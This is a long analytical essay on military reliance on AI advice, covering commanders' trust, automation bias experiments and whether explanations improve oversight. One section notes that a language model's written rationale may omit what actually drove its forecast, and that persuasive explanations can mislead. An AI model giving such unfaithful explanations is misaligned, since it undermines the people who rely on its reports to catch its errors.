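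One argument against requiring commanders to understand the method has three premises. The first is that advanced systems will find strategies that people would not. The second is that the more original a strategy is, the harder it will be for a commander to grasp. The third is that any explanation the system gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer. The conclusion is that a commander who acts only on advice she understands will reject the best advice, and may lose to an enemy who acts on advice without understanding it.

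The evidence that machines can be this original comes largely from games. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, Go masters first dismissed its 37th move in one game as a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and both players see the whole board, so a program can test its judgement over an enormous number of games, which is impossible with a campaign like Vicksburg. Vicksburg is also an unrepresentative example, because people remember the baffling plans that worked, while plans that looked reckless and were are probably more numerous.

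A bigger problem with the example is that Sherman understood the plan but disagreed with it. He knew the route and the aim, and he thought it would fail. A strategy may also be very hard to find but fairly easy to check once found, in which case originality and comprehensibility conflict less than Hill and Blair suppose. Their argument is strongest for advice that still baffles the staff after they have worked through it step by step, and it is unclear how much good military advice is like that.

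Hill and Blair propose that commanders compare the answers of several separately developed AI systems rather than take one on faith. Artillery crews use a similar check, firing only when independently calculated solutions match. If the AI systems agree, the commander has reason to trust the answer without an explanation of how they reached it. If they disagree, a person looks into why.

The value of agreement depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten. All three will be wrong together once in 1,000 cases if their errors are independent, but this could happen as often as once in ten if they all learned from the same flawed reports. Hill and Blair ask for different algorithms or different training data, and different data seem more important.

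This is a good idea for a routine filter. Whether a report matters is close to a yes-or-no question, and a cautious headquarters could keep any report that at least one of three filters marked as important.

Checking whether separate systems agree may defeat its own purpose for an operational plan. A gun has one correct setting for a given target, but a campaign may have many good plans, and a bold one is the least likely to occur to three planners separately. Grant would never have marched if he had needed Sherman to arrive at the same plan. Hill and Blair can answer that disagreement only sends the plan to a human rather than rejecting it. But that human must then judge a strange plan without an explanation, which is the problem they set out to solve. It might be better to have the other systems look for flaws in the plan, such as a bridge on the route that cannot bear the weight of a tank.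 The commander can check such an objection without knowing anything about the models.

Hill and Blair also mention in passing that Sherman "knew and trusted his superior". Sherman was relying on his experience with Grant, and a commander has no such experience with a new model.

### Plans that nobody can mark right or wrong

Anthony Pfaff, who like Hill works at the US Army War College, thinks reliability is the wrong test for a system that plans or predicts. Establishing reliability requires comparing a system's outputs with the truth. If a model identifies a tank in an image, an analyst can check the image. If it recommends a river crossing, nobody can know beforehand whether the crossing will succeed, and even the result may not show whether the recommendation was right. In *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), he points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available,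 and that a successful plan may rest on a spurious correlation. He borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not.

Pfaff concludes that commanders should judge how well staff and machines together fit their surroundings. This judgment has three parts. Representation concerns whether the system detects what matters and presents it clearly. Inference concerns whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations of what is going on. Adaptation concerns whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the staff revise them as results come in. He expects the staff to assess all three in every decision cycle.

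His longer study, *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), opens with an example. A model flags some armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out to be defending and too irregular to be attacking. The soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and the model updates its analysis as evidence arrives. The soldiers don't need to know how the model picked out the formation, but someone on the staff must know what its settings do.

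Pfaff's distinction is slightly odd, because staff can check some predictions about the future. They can score a fuel forecast 18 hours later, and after a few hundred forecasts they will know how often it is wrong. They can score predictions of enemy movements too. If a system gives a 70 per cent chance of attack on each of 50 occasions, the enemy should attack on about 35 of them. The important difference is whether results arrive often and clearly, and Pfaff is right that for a whole campaign they don't. He might answer that he presents fit as an addition to reliability, not a replacement for it. Even so, staff can break much of a plan into puzzles, such as whether the ford is passable in March, and check those as usual.

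He also adopts an argument from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. This is possible, but it depends on how many errors get through and how bad they are. If a poor system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and an alert staff catch 80, 20 get through. If a much better system makes one error and nobody catches it, it does more harm only if that error is more than 20 times as bad as a typical error from the poor system. A rare failure could be that bad, especially if an enemy causes it, but an army would be unwise to buy a worse system just to keep its officers attentive.

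The harder objection to Pfaff is that fit is difficult to measure. A staff that keeps changing its mind may look adaptive whether or not it is getting closer to the truth. He says a predator need not catch everything it chases, only enough to survive, but an army may not get a second chance after a failed campaign. His measures would be more convincing if he showed that headquarters scoring well on them also win more exercises.

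Pfaff accepts ordinary measures of reliability for a filter. But a filter might well treat the odd formation in his valley example as noise, and the staff would then never have a mystery to work on. For an operational plan, his approach would have the commander learn what the plan assumes about the enemy and which signs would show that it was wrong. This requires a lot of understanding, but nearly all of it is about the war rather than the model.

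### Whether a model is like a subordinate

Several of these arguments draw on the idea that commanders already rely on people whose minds they cannot inspect. Wood argues that trust cannot require transparency, because humans are opaque and armies trust them anyway. He is right, but commanders have other grounds for trusting a subordinate, some of which do not apply to a model.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) go through those grounds one at a time. They favour extending mission command to machines. Under mission command, a commander sets the aim and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. Their table of its principles, which takes its verdicts on machines from a 2020 study, lists machines as competent and able to accept risk. It gives "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative, and "no" for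 mutual trust. They write that a commander may have confidence in a machine, but the machine does not trust her back. Today's language models can follow a written order better than anything available in 2020, so some of the mixed verdicts may now be too harsh, but the "no" for mutual trust still seems right.

A commander knows roughly what a captain learned at staff college and can predict much of what he will do without asking. His mistakes also tend to resemble ones she has made or seen, and if he can plan a river crossing, she can assume he can count trucks. She cannot safely assume that an AI model's mistakes will be familiar or that its skill at a hard task extends to easier ones, since it may plan the crossing well and then miscount the trucks.

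A commander can also question her captain. His answers may not reveal how he really reached his conclusion, because people invent reasons too, as psychologists have long known. But questioning gives her facts to check, such as the date of a bridge inspection, and commits the captain to them. A language model can also provide such facts, and a commander should ask for them whether or not they played any part in its answer, but the model cannot stake its reputation on them. Experiments on whether such explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results.

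That commitment counts because of the threat of punishment. A captain who claims to have checked a bridge and hasn't may lose his career, so he has a reason to check it or to admit that he didn't. Developers can retrain a model that makes things up, but retraining only repairs the model and can't deter it beforehand, so the penalty has to fall on a person. Balis and O'Neill tell how French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army brought in machines to pack their parachutes. The army restored some of it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed. One safe landing is very weak evidence that a machine works, but the jump showed the soldiers that the supervisor had every reason to keep it working.

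Wood's handler has a similar role, as long as she can foresee the failures she is responsible for. If the same fault appears in every brigade at once, punishing one handler will not prevent the next fault, and the blame probably belongs with the developers or whoever approved the system.

A model can also be tested more extensively than a captain, who would not put up with sorting the same 10,000 reports every week so that his commander could count his errors. A model can do this overnight. Balis and O'Neill note that ARTUµ, an algorithm that controlled the sensors on a US spy plane in 2020, went through more than a million training simulations in just over a month. For a routine filter, testing on that scale can largely replace the shared background, questioning and fear of punishment that make a human clerk trustworthy.

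Repeated testing cannot show that an operational plan is reliable, because nobody can run the real campaign a thousand times. The commander needs someone who has gone through the plan, can answer questions about it and will face consequences if a necessary check, such as a bridge inspection, was never made. An officer who adopts a machine's plan as her own can fill that role. She must understand the plan thoroughly, but she doesn't need to know how the model produced it.

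## Experiments on when military users follow or reject AI advice

Several of the arguments about understanding depend on the testable claim that people who know more about AI make better use of its advice. In the usual experiment, participants do a short task, an adviser agrees or disagrees with their answers, and researchers count how often they change them. The participants in the three main experiments here were members of the public, American cadets and Australian trainee officers. These experiments are better evidence about operators at a screen than about commanders, who must decide whether a system may act without anyone watching.

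### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person looked at pictures of aircraft and used a few features of their shape to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit, in which they were told whether they were right. In the next ten rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and some of its features were hidden.

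In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right or wrong.

They also scored each person's background in AI from two quiz questions, how much they had heard or read about it, and whether they had written programs or used AI products. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. In their view, people who know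 nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too readily, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

This would be a problem for an army that plans to give every officer a half-day course on AI, since the course might move them from the first group to the second. But the 20, 25 and 16 per cent figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they show how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much. The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. People in the middle group did rely too much on this adviser, though they had no way of knowing it. If the adviser had been right nine times in ten, their readiness to switch would have helped them.

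People who did badly during practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background. However, few people had that much background. The quiz was also so hard that only 25 people in the whole survey got both questions completely right, so Horowitz and Kahn gave it a weight of only one-fifth in their index. The index therefore measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it. One quiz question asked people to pick out the main types of machine learning, which tests general knowledge of AI methods rather than knowledge of how often this algorithm mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

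Later research casts some doubt on the top end of the curve. RealKM (2025) describes two studies in which people used AI to solve problems from a law school admission test. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared, and people who knew more about AI tended to overestimate how well they had done. Solving reasoning problems is very different from identifying aircraft, but the result makes it harder to assume that people who know more about AI are better at judging when to rely on it.

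### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They recruited the cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, so the group was not limited to those who liked technology. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

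They then looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a person could check the aircraft against the guide to see whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
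| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less than half as prone to automation bias as the civilians, but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

The adjusted chances of following wrong advice are about twice the raw ones because they cover only the trials in which the advice was wrong. The raw figure of 3.9 per cent is 20 cases out of all 516 trials, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Counting only the trials with wrong advice gives 20 out of 258, or 7.8 per cent, and 143 out of 796, or 18 per cent. The adjusted figures differ slightly from these because they also allow for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. The higher figures are the better measure of how often an officer will follow a system's mistakes.

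The result on rejecting right advice is much less reliable. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice came in four-ninths of the rounds, which makes about 524 trials. That is so close to 516 that the count seems to include trials in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, got matching advice and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting good advice. If the cadets did as well as they had during practice, about 200 of the 229 cases of rejected good advice would be of this kind.

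The timed rounds were harder than practice, so the number of real refusals is probably larger than 29. Even so, 44 per cent is a poor measure of distrust, and the two groups could easily differ despite their similar figures. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The study is not good evidence that soldiers reject nearly half of the good advice they get.

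The gap in following wrong advice looks more solid, but the practice scores suggest it may exist because the cadets were better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent on a question with two possible answers, so many of them were close to guessing even with no time limit, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to a machine's. The cadets could do the task, which let them see when the AI was wrong. Kahn and colleagues did allow for practice scores and found that they made no detectable difference. But skill could have two opposite effects that cancelled out, because skilled people are better at sticking to a right answer but also start with more right answers that wrong advice could change.

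If skill at the task explains the gap, armies should worry about operators who lose the ability to do a job by hand after a machine takes it over. A supply officer who has never estimated fuel use herself is in much the same position as the civilians.

### Testing and background knowledge

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had completed testing (8.5 per cent of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). They switched about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). The civilians of the same age switched about equally often in either case, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues give the cadets' overall switching rate as 14 per cent elsewhere in the study, presumably because they counted different trials, so the ratio between these figures is more reliable than their size.

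The cadets knew about the adviser only from a single sentence, which didn't describe the type of model, the training data or how the algorithm distinguished one wing from another. They still adjusted how much they relied on it, which gives some support to the view that people can decide how far to rely on a system without understanding how it works.

The support is limited, because the sentence gave no error rate and was in effect misleading. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others. The cadets' trust followed the description of the adviser, not its reliability, which is understandable since they had nothing else to go on. A supplier's assurance that its software has been extensively tested could have the same effect on a headquarters. An officer would be wise to ask how many errors the testers found, and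 in what conditions.

In the larger survey, the description of testing mattered mostly to people who already had a fairly high opinion of AI, and had little effect on those whose trust in AI was below the median. If officers respond similarly, a good test record will do more to guide those who already favour AI than to persuade sceptics.

Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain why the cadets did better than the civilians. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on the knowledge questions, and West Point's theme for that academic year was humans and machines. But if knowledge explained the gap, people who knew more should have made fewer errors than others in their own group, and Kahn and colleagues found no sign of this. Once they controlled for whether someone was a cadet, that person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The estimate pointed very slightly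 toward people with more background following it more often.

Being a West Point cadet was associated with fewer errors, but the study does not show why. The reason could be military training, a habit of checking, the academy's selection of applicants, skill at the task, or taking a test about enemy aircraft more seriously. Kahn and colleagues think the training helps but say they cannot prove it. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", and the evidence supports little more than that. The headline overstates the finding, because nobody tested the cadets before and after their training.

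The study also does not show that knowledge is useless, because the index is crude and the analysis assumed that each extra bit of background would push errors in the same direction. If errors rise with a little knowledge and fall with a lot, as Horowitz and Kahn had proposed, a straight line fitted to the data could be almost flat. None of the experiments here included the comparison needed to settle the matter, in which researchers would teach one randomly chosen group how the algorithm works, tell a second group how often and when it fails, tell a third nothing, and compare their mistakes.

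### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether AI labels change decisions to shoot. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached and took out either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainees' orders were to fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

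About a third of the clips carried correct text labels, like those that commercial image-recognition software adds to a video feed, a third carried incorrect labels and a third had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage and made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that these trainees had ignored the labels because they could see well enough without them, so they blurred the footage for another 27. Those trainees made the right decision 69.4 per cent of the time with correct labels, 66.7 per cent with none and 72.2 per cent with incorrect ones. None of the differences was statistically significant, and trainees in the second group did best with incorrect labels, which suggests that the differences were mostly noise.

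Many trainees shot the person holding the camera, which had an unusual shape, so the labels had room to improve their decisions. For clear footage of a stranger in military clothing with an incorrect label, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate a 94 per cent chance of the right decision if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent if he held the camera. A correct label might have prevented some of these errors. However, the researchers estimated one average effect of labels for rifles and cameras together, so a benefit that appeared only with the camera might not show up in their estimate.

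The experiment was also small. In the blurred round, each kind of label accounted for only about 108 decisions, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily be chance. A difference that large would matter a great deal to an army that deployed such labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, are therefore right to call the difference undetectable, but there may still have been one.

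Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees disregarded the labels because of a warning. In a briefing of about ten minutes before the experiment, the trainees learned about the limits of AI target recognition and heard that labels could be wrong. Many also said afterwards that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Ignoring the labels was good judgement because about half of those they saw were wrong, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. If 95 in 100 labels had been right, the same warning and one early mistake might have led trainees to ignore a useful system. Because every trainee received the briefing, nobody can tell how much it affected the result.

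Other research suggests that a warning alone has less effect than this explanation requires. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of image. On those images, the error rate was 32 per cent for people who had read a warning about AI errors, 35 per cent for people who had not, and only 4 per cent for people working without the AI. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, when the error rates were 15 per cent with the warning and 24 per cent without it. A general warning may be too vague to act on until people know which cases the AI gets wrong.

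Whether people can check the advice for themselves probably matters more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported almost the opposite of the Australian result. Its 135 participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as enemies or allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it was an enemy or an ally and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot that had described itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, close to guessing.

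The Australian gunners could keep looking at the stranger's hands, even in blurred footage, whereas Holbrook's participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory. Both groups knew the machine could be wrong. People in the aircraft surveys also switched more often in the harder rounds. Knowing that a system makes mistakes seems to be of limited use to someone who has no independent way to find them, which supports the British advice to work out what other sources an operator has. A staff officer who has only a fuel forecast is more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian gunners.

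The Australian trainees were poor judges of how the labels affected them. With blurred footage, 38 per cent of responses about correct labels said the labels had a good influence, and 45 per cent of responses about incorrect labels said they had a bad one, but the trainees' decisions hardly differed. The trainees were also very confident, even when they were wrong. Surveys that ask officers what would make them trust AI have the same weakness, since people may not know what influences them.

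### From cadets to a working headquarters

Cadets differ from the officers who will use these systems in the next few years. Horowitz himself said that the West Point cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Older officers have more experience in their jobs and perhaps less with AI, and it is hard to guess which difference matters more.

Evidence from medicine suggests that experience only partly protects users from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists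 and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

The radiologists' error rates were far higher than the cadets', perhaps because a run of good advice had given them a reason to trust the system. The aircraft task and the Australian labels gave no such reason, because their advice was wrong about half the time. A headquarters would not adopt a system that inaccurate, or would soon stop using it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The cadets' 8.3 per cent may therefore be too low for an officer who has seen a system get its last 200 forecasts right, though it could be too high for one who has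 time to check and will answer for the result. The stakes probably matter too. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises targeting experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, in which researchers found more aversion than bias, especially when many civilians might be harmed.

The tasks were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Participants were not working late into a long night shift, monitoring several other screens, or being pressed for an answer by a superior. Fatigue and a heavy workload would probably make people rely on the AI more, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

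Another problem with comparing the cadets and civilians is that the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures of aircraft had not changed and that the average person's knowledge of AI had probably not changed much. The first point is true but doesn't help much, because people's attitudes to machine advice may have changed. By 2025 many people of the cadets' age had used a chatbot and caught it making something up, which few could have done in 2022. Some of the cadets' caution may therefore come from when they were surveyed rather than from their academy. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests the reverse, that a little more exposure would have made civilians rely on AI more. Only surveying a new group of civilians could show which is right, and recruiting one would be cheap.

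None of these experiments tested the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it. This is the most serious gap for the filters that headquarters already use, because officers whose software discards reports run that risk all day. In the West Point rounds without advice, the cadets read that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to change their answers, so the researchers could not see whether the absence of advice made anyone careless. An exercise could test for this bias by planting an important report, letting the filter drop it, and giving the staff another clue that it exists, such as a patrol mentioning it on the radio. The examiners could then count how many officers look for the report.

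## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

Kahn and colleagues told the West Point cadets whether an adviser had finished its testing, but not why it identified an aircraft as an enemy. The Australian trainees also saw labels without reasons. Seeing a system's reasons can make bad advice more convincing, although many people expect it to help officers accept good advice and catch bad advice. In several of the experiments on explanations, the researchers measured trust or approval instead of mistakes, so the results don't show which effect occurred.

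### What an explanation can consist of

Take the forecast that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours. Designers could put any of these beside it:

| Kind of explanation | Example | What it reveals about the method |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Last fuel reading, taken nine hours ago | Only which data the system had |
| Influential features | The long drive took 8.5 hours off the forecast, the heat 3.5 | Roughly how this output depends on the inputs |
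| Similar past cases | Three companies that ran dry after 16 to 20 hours in hot weather | Nothing, unless the model works by comparing cases |
| Confidence figure | 85 per cent | Nothing |
| Written rationale | A sentence blaming the heat and the distance driven | Possibly something, but the reader can't tell |

Source data are the easiest to use because the officer can check them. She can radio Bravo and ask what the gauges read now.

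A list of influential features comes closer to the method. One common technique uses Shapley values, from game theory. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a feature's average contribution across all possible combinations with the others. Suppose the system forecasts 30 hours for an average company, 22 if it considers only Bravo's long drive, 27 if it considers only the heat, and 18 if it considers both. The drive takes off eight hours if it is counted first and nine if it is counted after the heat, so its share is the average, 8.5. The heat takes off three hours if it is counted first and four if it is counted second, so its share is 3.5. The two shares add up to the 12-hour difference between 30 and 18.

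This calculation uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it describes the model's behavior but not its internal workings. It also can't show whether the model is right to connect heat with fuel. Newen and colleagues add that non-experts often find Shapley values hard to interpret, and that explanations that ignore a model's uncertainty can be inconsistent.

A confidence figure is a claim about the system's limits, and an officer can't tell from the figure alone whether forecasts marked 85 per cent are right 85 per cent of the time.

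Explanations can also cover a whole model instead of one output. Newen and colleagues studied a display that maps a set of handwritten digits and shows examples of those the model rates as certain and uncertain. Uncertainty makes sense if the digits are scrawled, but if they are neatly written, something is probably wrong with the model. A commander could read an overview like this without knowing how a neural network works.

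A written rationale seems to disclose the most about the method, but it may be misleading. A language model generates text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text before it, so reasons it writes after a forecast cannot have produced that forecast. When it writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning does affect the forecast, but so does everything else in the model's input, including things the reasoning leaves out.

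For example, the reports the model reads might include a colonel's remark that Bravo always runs short. The model forecasts 18 hours and cites the heat and the distance. A tester could delete the remark and run the model again. If the forecast rose to 30 hours, the remark had lowered the original forecast, although the rationale never mentioned it. An officer who sees only one forecast cannot discover this. The problem is worse if a separate language model puts a numerical forecaster's results into words, because the language model has no access to the calculation it describes.

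### Approving strikes in a replica targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), in *Black Box Warfare*, tested explanations on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments in which participants considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the AI system or human officers. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap.

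The detail seems to have been evidence about the target. A reader who commented on the summary at Schneier on Security describes it as three points of source data, added to the strike scenarios in the second experiment. If so, participants learned more about why the target might be legitimate, but little about how the model had weighed the evidence. People who can see the evidence may care less about who collected it. This somewhat supports Sullivan's view that commanders need to see the basis of a recommendation, but not the idea that they must understand the method.

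The reader's description also suggests that the effect comes from comparing the two experiments, not from randomly assigning half of one group to receive the detail. If so, other differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the effect.

A more serious problem is that the abstract and Shereshevsky's account report how willing people were to approve strikes, but not whether any of the recommendations were wrong. Approving fewer of the AI's strikes was a mistake only if its recommendations were as good as the human officers'. Someone who knows nothing about a system's record might reasonably want more evidence before approving a strike that could kill many civilians.

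Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are justified and 20 are mistakes, and researchers try out two explanations.

| | No explanation | Explanation that exposes errors | Explanation that only persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified strikes approved (of 80) | 56 | 72 | 64 |
| Mistaken strikes approved (of 20) | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| All strikes approved | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Both explanations raise the number of approvals from 70 to 80, but one prevents six mistaken strikes and the other adds two. A researcher who counted only approvals would report the same success for both. The results from Israel fit either pattern, so they are not evidence that explanations improved calibration.

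Shereshevsky also reports that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. They measured bias by comparing people's responses to the AI with their responses to human officers, so a person who approved nine in ten mistaken strikes from either source would show no bias. The finding still counts against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine more than to a colleague. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on the conditions that increase or reduce reliance.

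According to the same reader's comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. None of these factors affects whether a recommendation is correct, which is another reason to be careful about treating approval as a sign of good judgement.

### Trust and agreement in medical triage

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians with no medical training to decide which of two casualties to treat. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on AI that could make triage decisions without human oversight. After choosing, participants saw what an artificial decision-maker had chosen in similar cases, which was either the same as their own choice or the opposite. Some participants saw its reasons automatically, others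 had to press a button to see them, and the rest got none. All participants then rated how much they trusted the decision-maker.

Smith and colleagues' estimates don't support their plausible conclusion that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, and so reinforce trust instead of creating it. Among people who disagreed with the decision-maker, those given no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of a higher trust rating, compared with those who could press the button. Among people who agreed, the same ratio works out at about 0.90. The lack of an explanation therefore seemed to matter more to people who disagreed, which is the reverse of the published conclusion. This pattern could easily be chance, since neither the 0.64 nor the difference between the two ratios was statistically significant.

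Showing the reasons automatically made almost no difference compared with leaving them behind a button. The clearest result was that agreement nearly doubled the odds of a higher rating among people who had the button. But agreement accounted for only roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted the decision-maker. The correlation was 0.15 among the 218 participants from Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 from Amazon's marketplace for online tasks.

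The triage cases had no right answers, because the programme concerns situations in which trusted experts disagree. Researchers therefore could not count how often participants trusted a bad decision. Where right answers do exist, agreement is a poor reason to trust a system, because an officer who trusts it for agreeing with her will also trust it when it repeats her mistakes.

Researchers also often ask whether people like an explanation. In *Explainable agency* (2024), 123 online participants played an analyst who had to spot when a reasoning system was reaching an important conclusion, and a second study used five industry experts with defence backgrounds. The questions for rating explanations included whether they were complete, satisfying and trustworthy. Designers can use such ratings to make a display clearer, but a person could sincerely give top marks to the explanation of a wrong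 answer. The ratings are still better than nothing. Newen and colleagues complain that computer scientists often claim that people can interpret a new technique without testing this, or test it on very few people.

### When explanations expose errors

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI systems. For some questions, the team first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. Because quiz questions have right answers and the team's first answer was recorded, the researchers could count how often the team rejected a correct suggestion and how often it adopted a wrong one.

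In one question, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly answered nitrogen, which is number seven, between boron at five and fluorine at nine. One AI system also answered nitrogen, with 87 per cent confidence. The other reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence. The team kept nitrogen. It would have switched to the wrong answer if it had followed the higher confidence figure, but anyone who read the reasoning could redo the sum.

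The explanation was useful here because it contained a step the players could check. If a rationale for the fuel forecast cites a reading of 40 per cent and the gauge shows 70, the officer has found a problem, regardless of how the model reached its forecast. But if the reading is correct, she has confirmed only that one fact, and the forecast may still be wrong because the rationale might have left out the colonel's remark.

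Overall, the teams and the AI systems did better together than either did alone. The teams failed to take up correct AI answers 3.9 per cent of the time and gave up correct answers of their own for wrong ones 1.7 per cent of the time. But when one of the AI systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct AI answers 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues found that highly skilled teams were especially prone to trusting a system because it agreed with them. These results are a problem for Hill and Blair's proposal to rely on agreement between separate systems, because a wrong second opinion can make the first mistake harder to correct.

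Players abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. The clues may not be the cause, because the researchers did not assign the explanations at random. Each AI system wrote its own, so the systems that cited clues may have been better, or may have cited them mostly on easier questions.

The players also tended to trust explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, although coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were better signs that the AI was right. A staff officer could make the same mistake with a recommendation that quotes three intelligence reports. She can easily check that the quotations are genuine, but she also has to check whether the reports support the conclusion.

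Confidence figures did no better. When the players and an AI system disagreed, choosing an answer by the model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance. The systems, which used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were 30 to 80 per cent accurate. Current models would get more of the questions right, and their confidence figures may be better too. But players would probably still be drawn to quotations, and a better model may write more convincing explanations for the answers it still gets wrong.

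Practice also seemed to help, as the teams' share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over successive rounds. The teams could have been learning which AI systems to believe, getting better at reading the explanations, or working better together.

Teaching people about the method might also help them interpret explanations. Smith and colleagues cite work by Mahmood and colleagues in which people took part in a mock training of a model and handled its data. The participants came to understand the system more accurately and said they trusted it more. The added trust is an improvement only if the system deserved more trust than they had given it before.

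### Time pressure and unread explanations

An operator who receives 60 recommendations an hour has a minute for each. If an explanation takes 40 seconds to read, she has 20 seconds left to check the recommendation against anything else. She may do better to skip the explanation and look at the drone footage. A shorter explanation would save time, but Wood objects that one short enough to read in a fight will probably leave out what matters.

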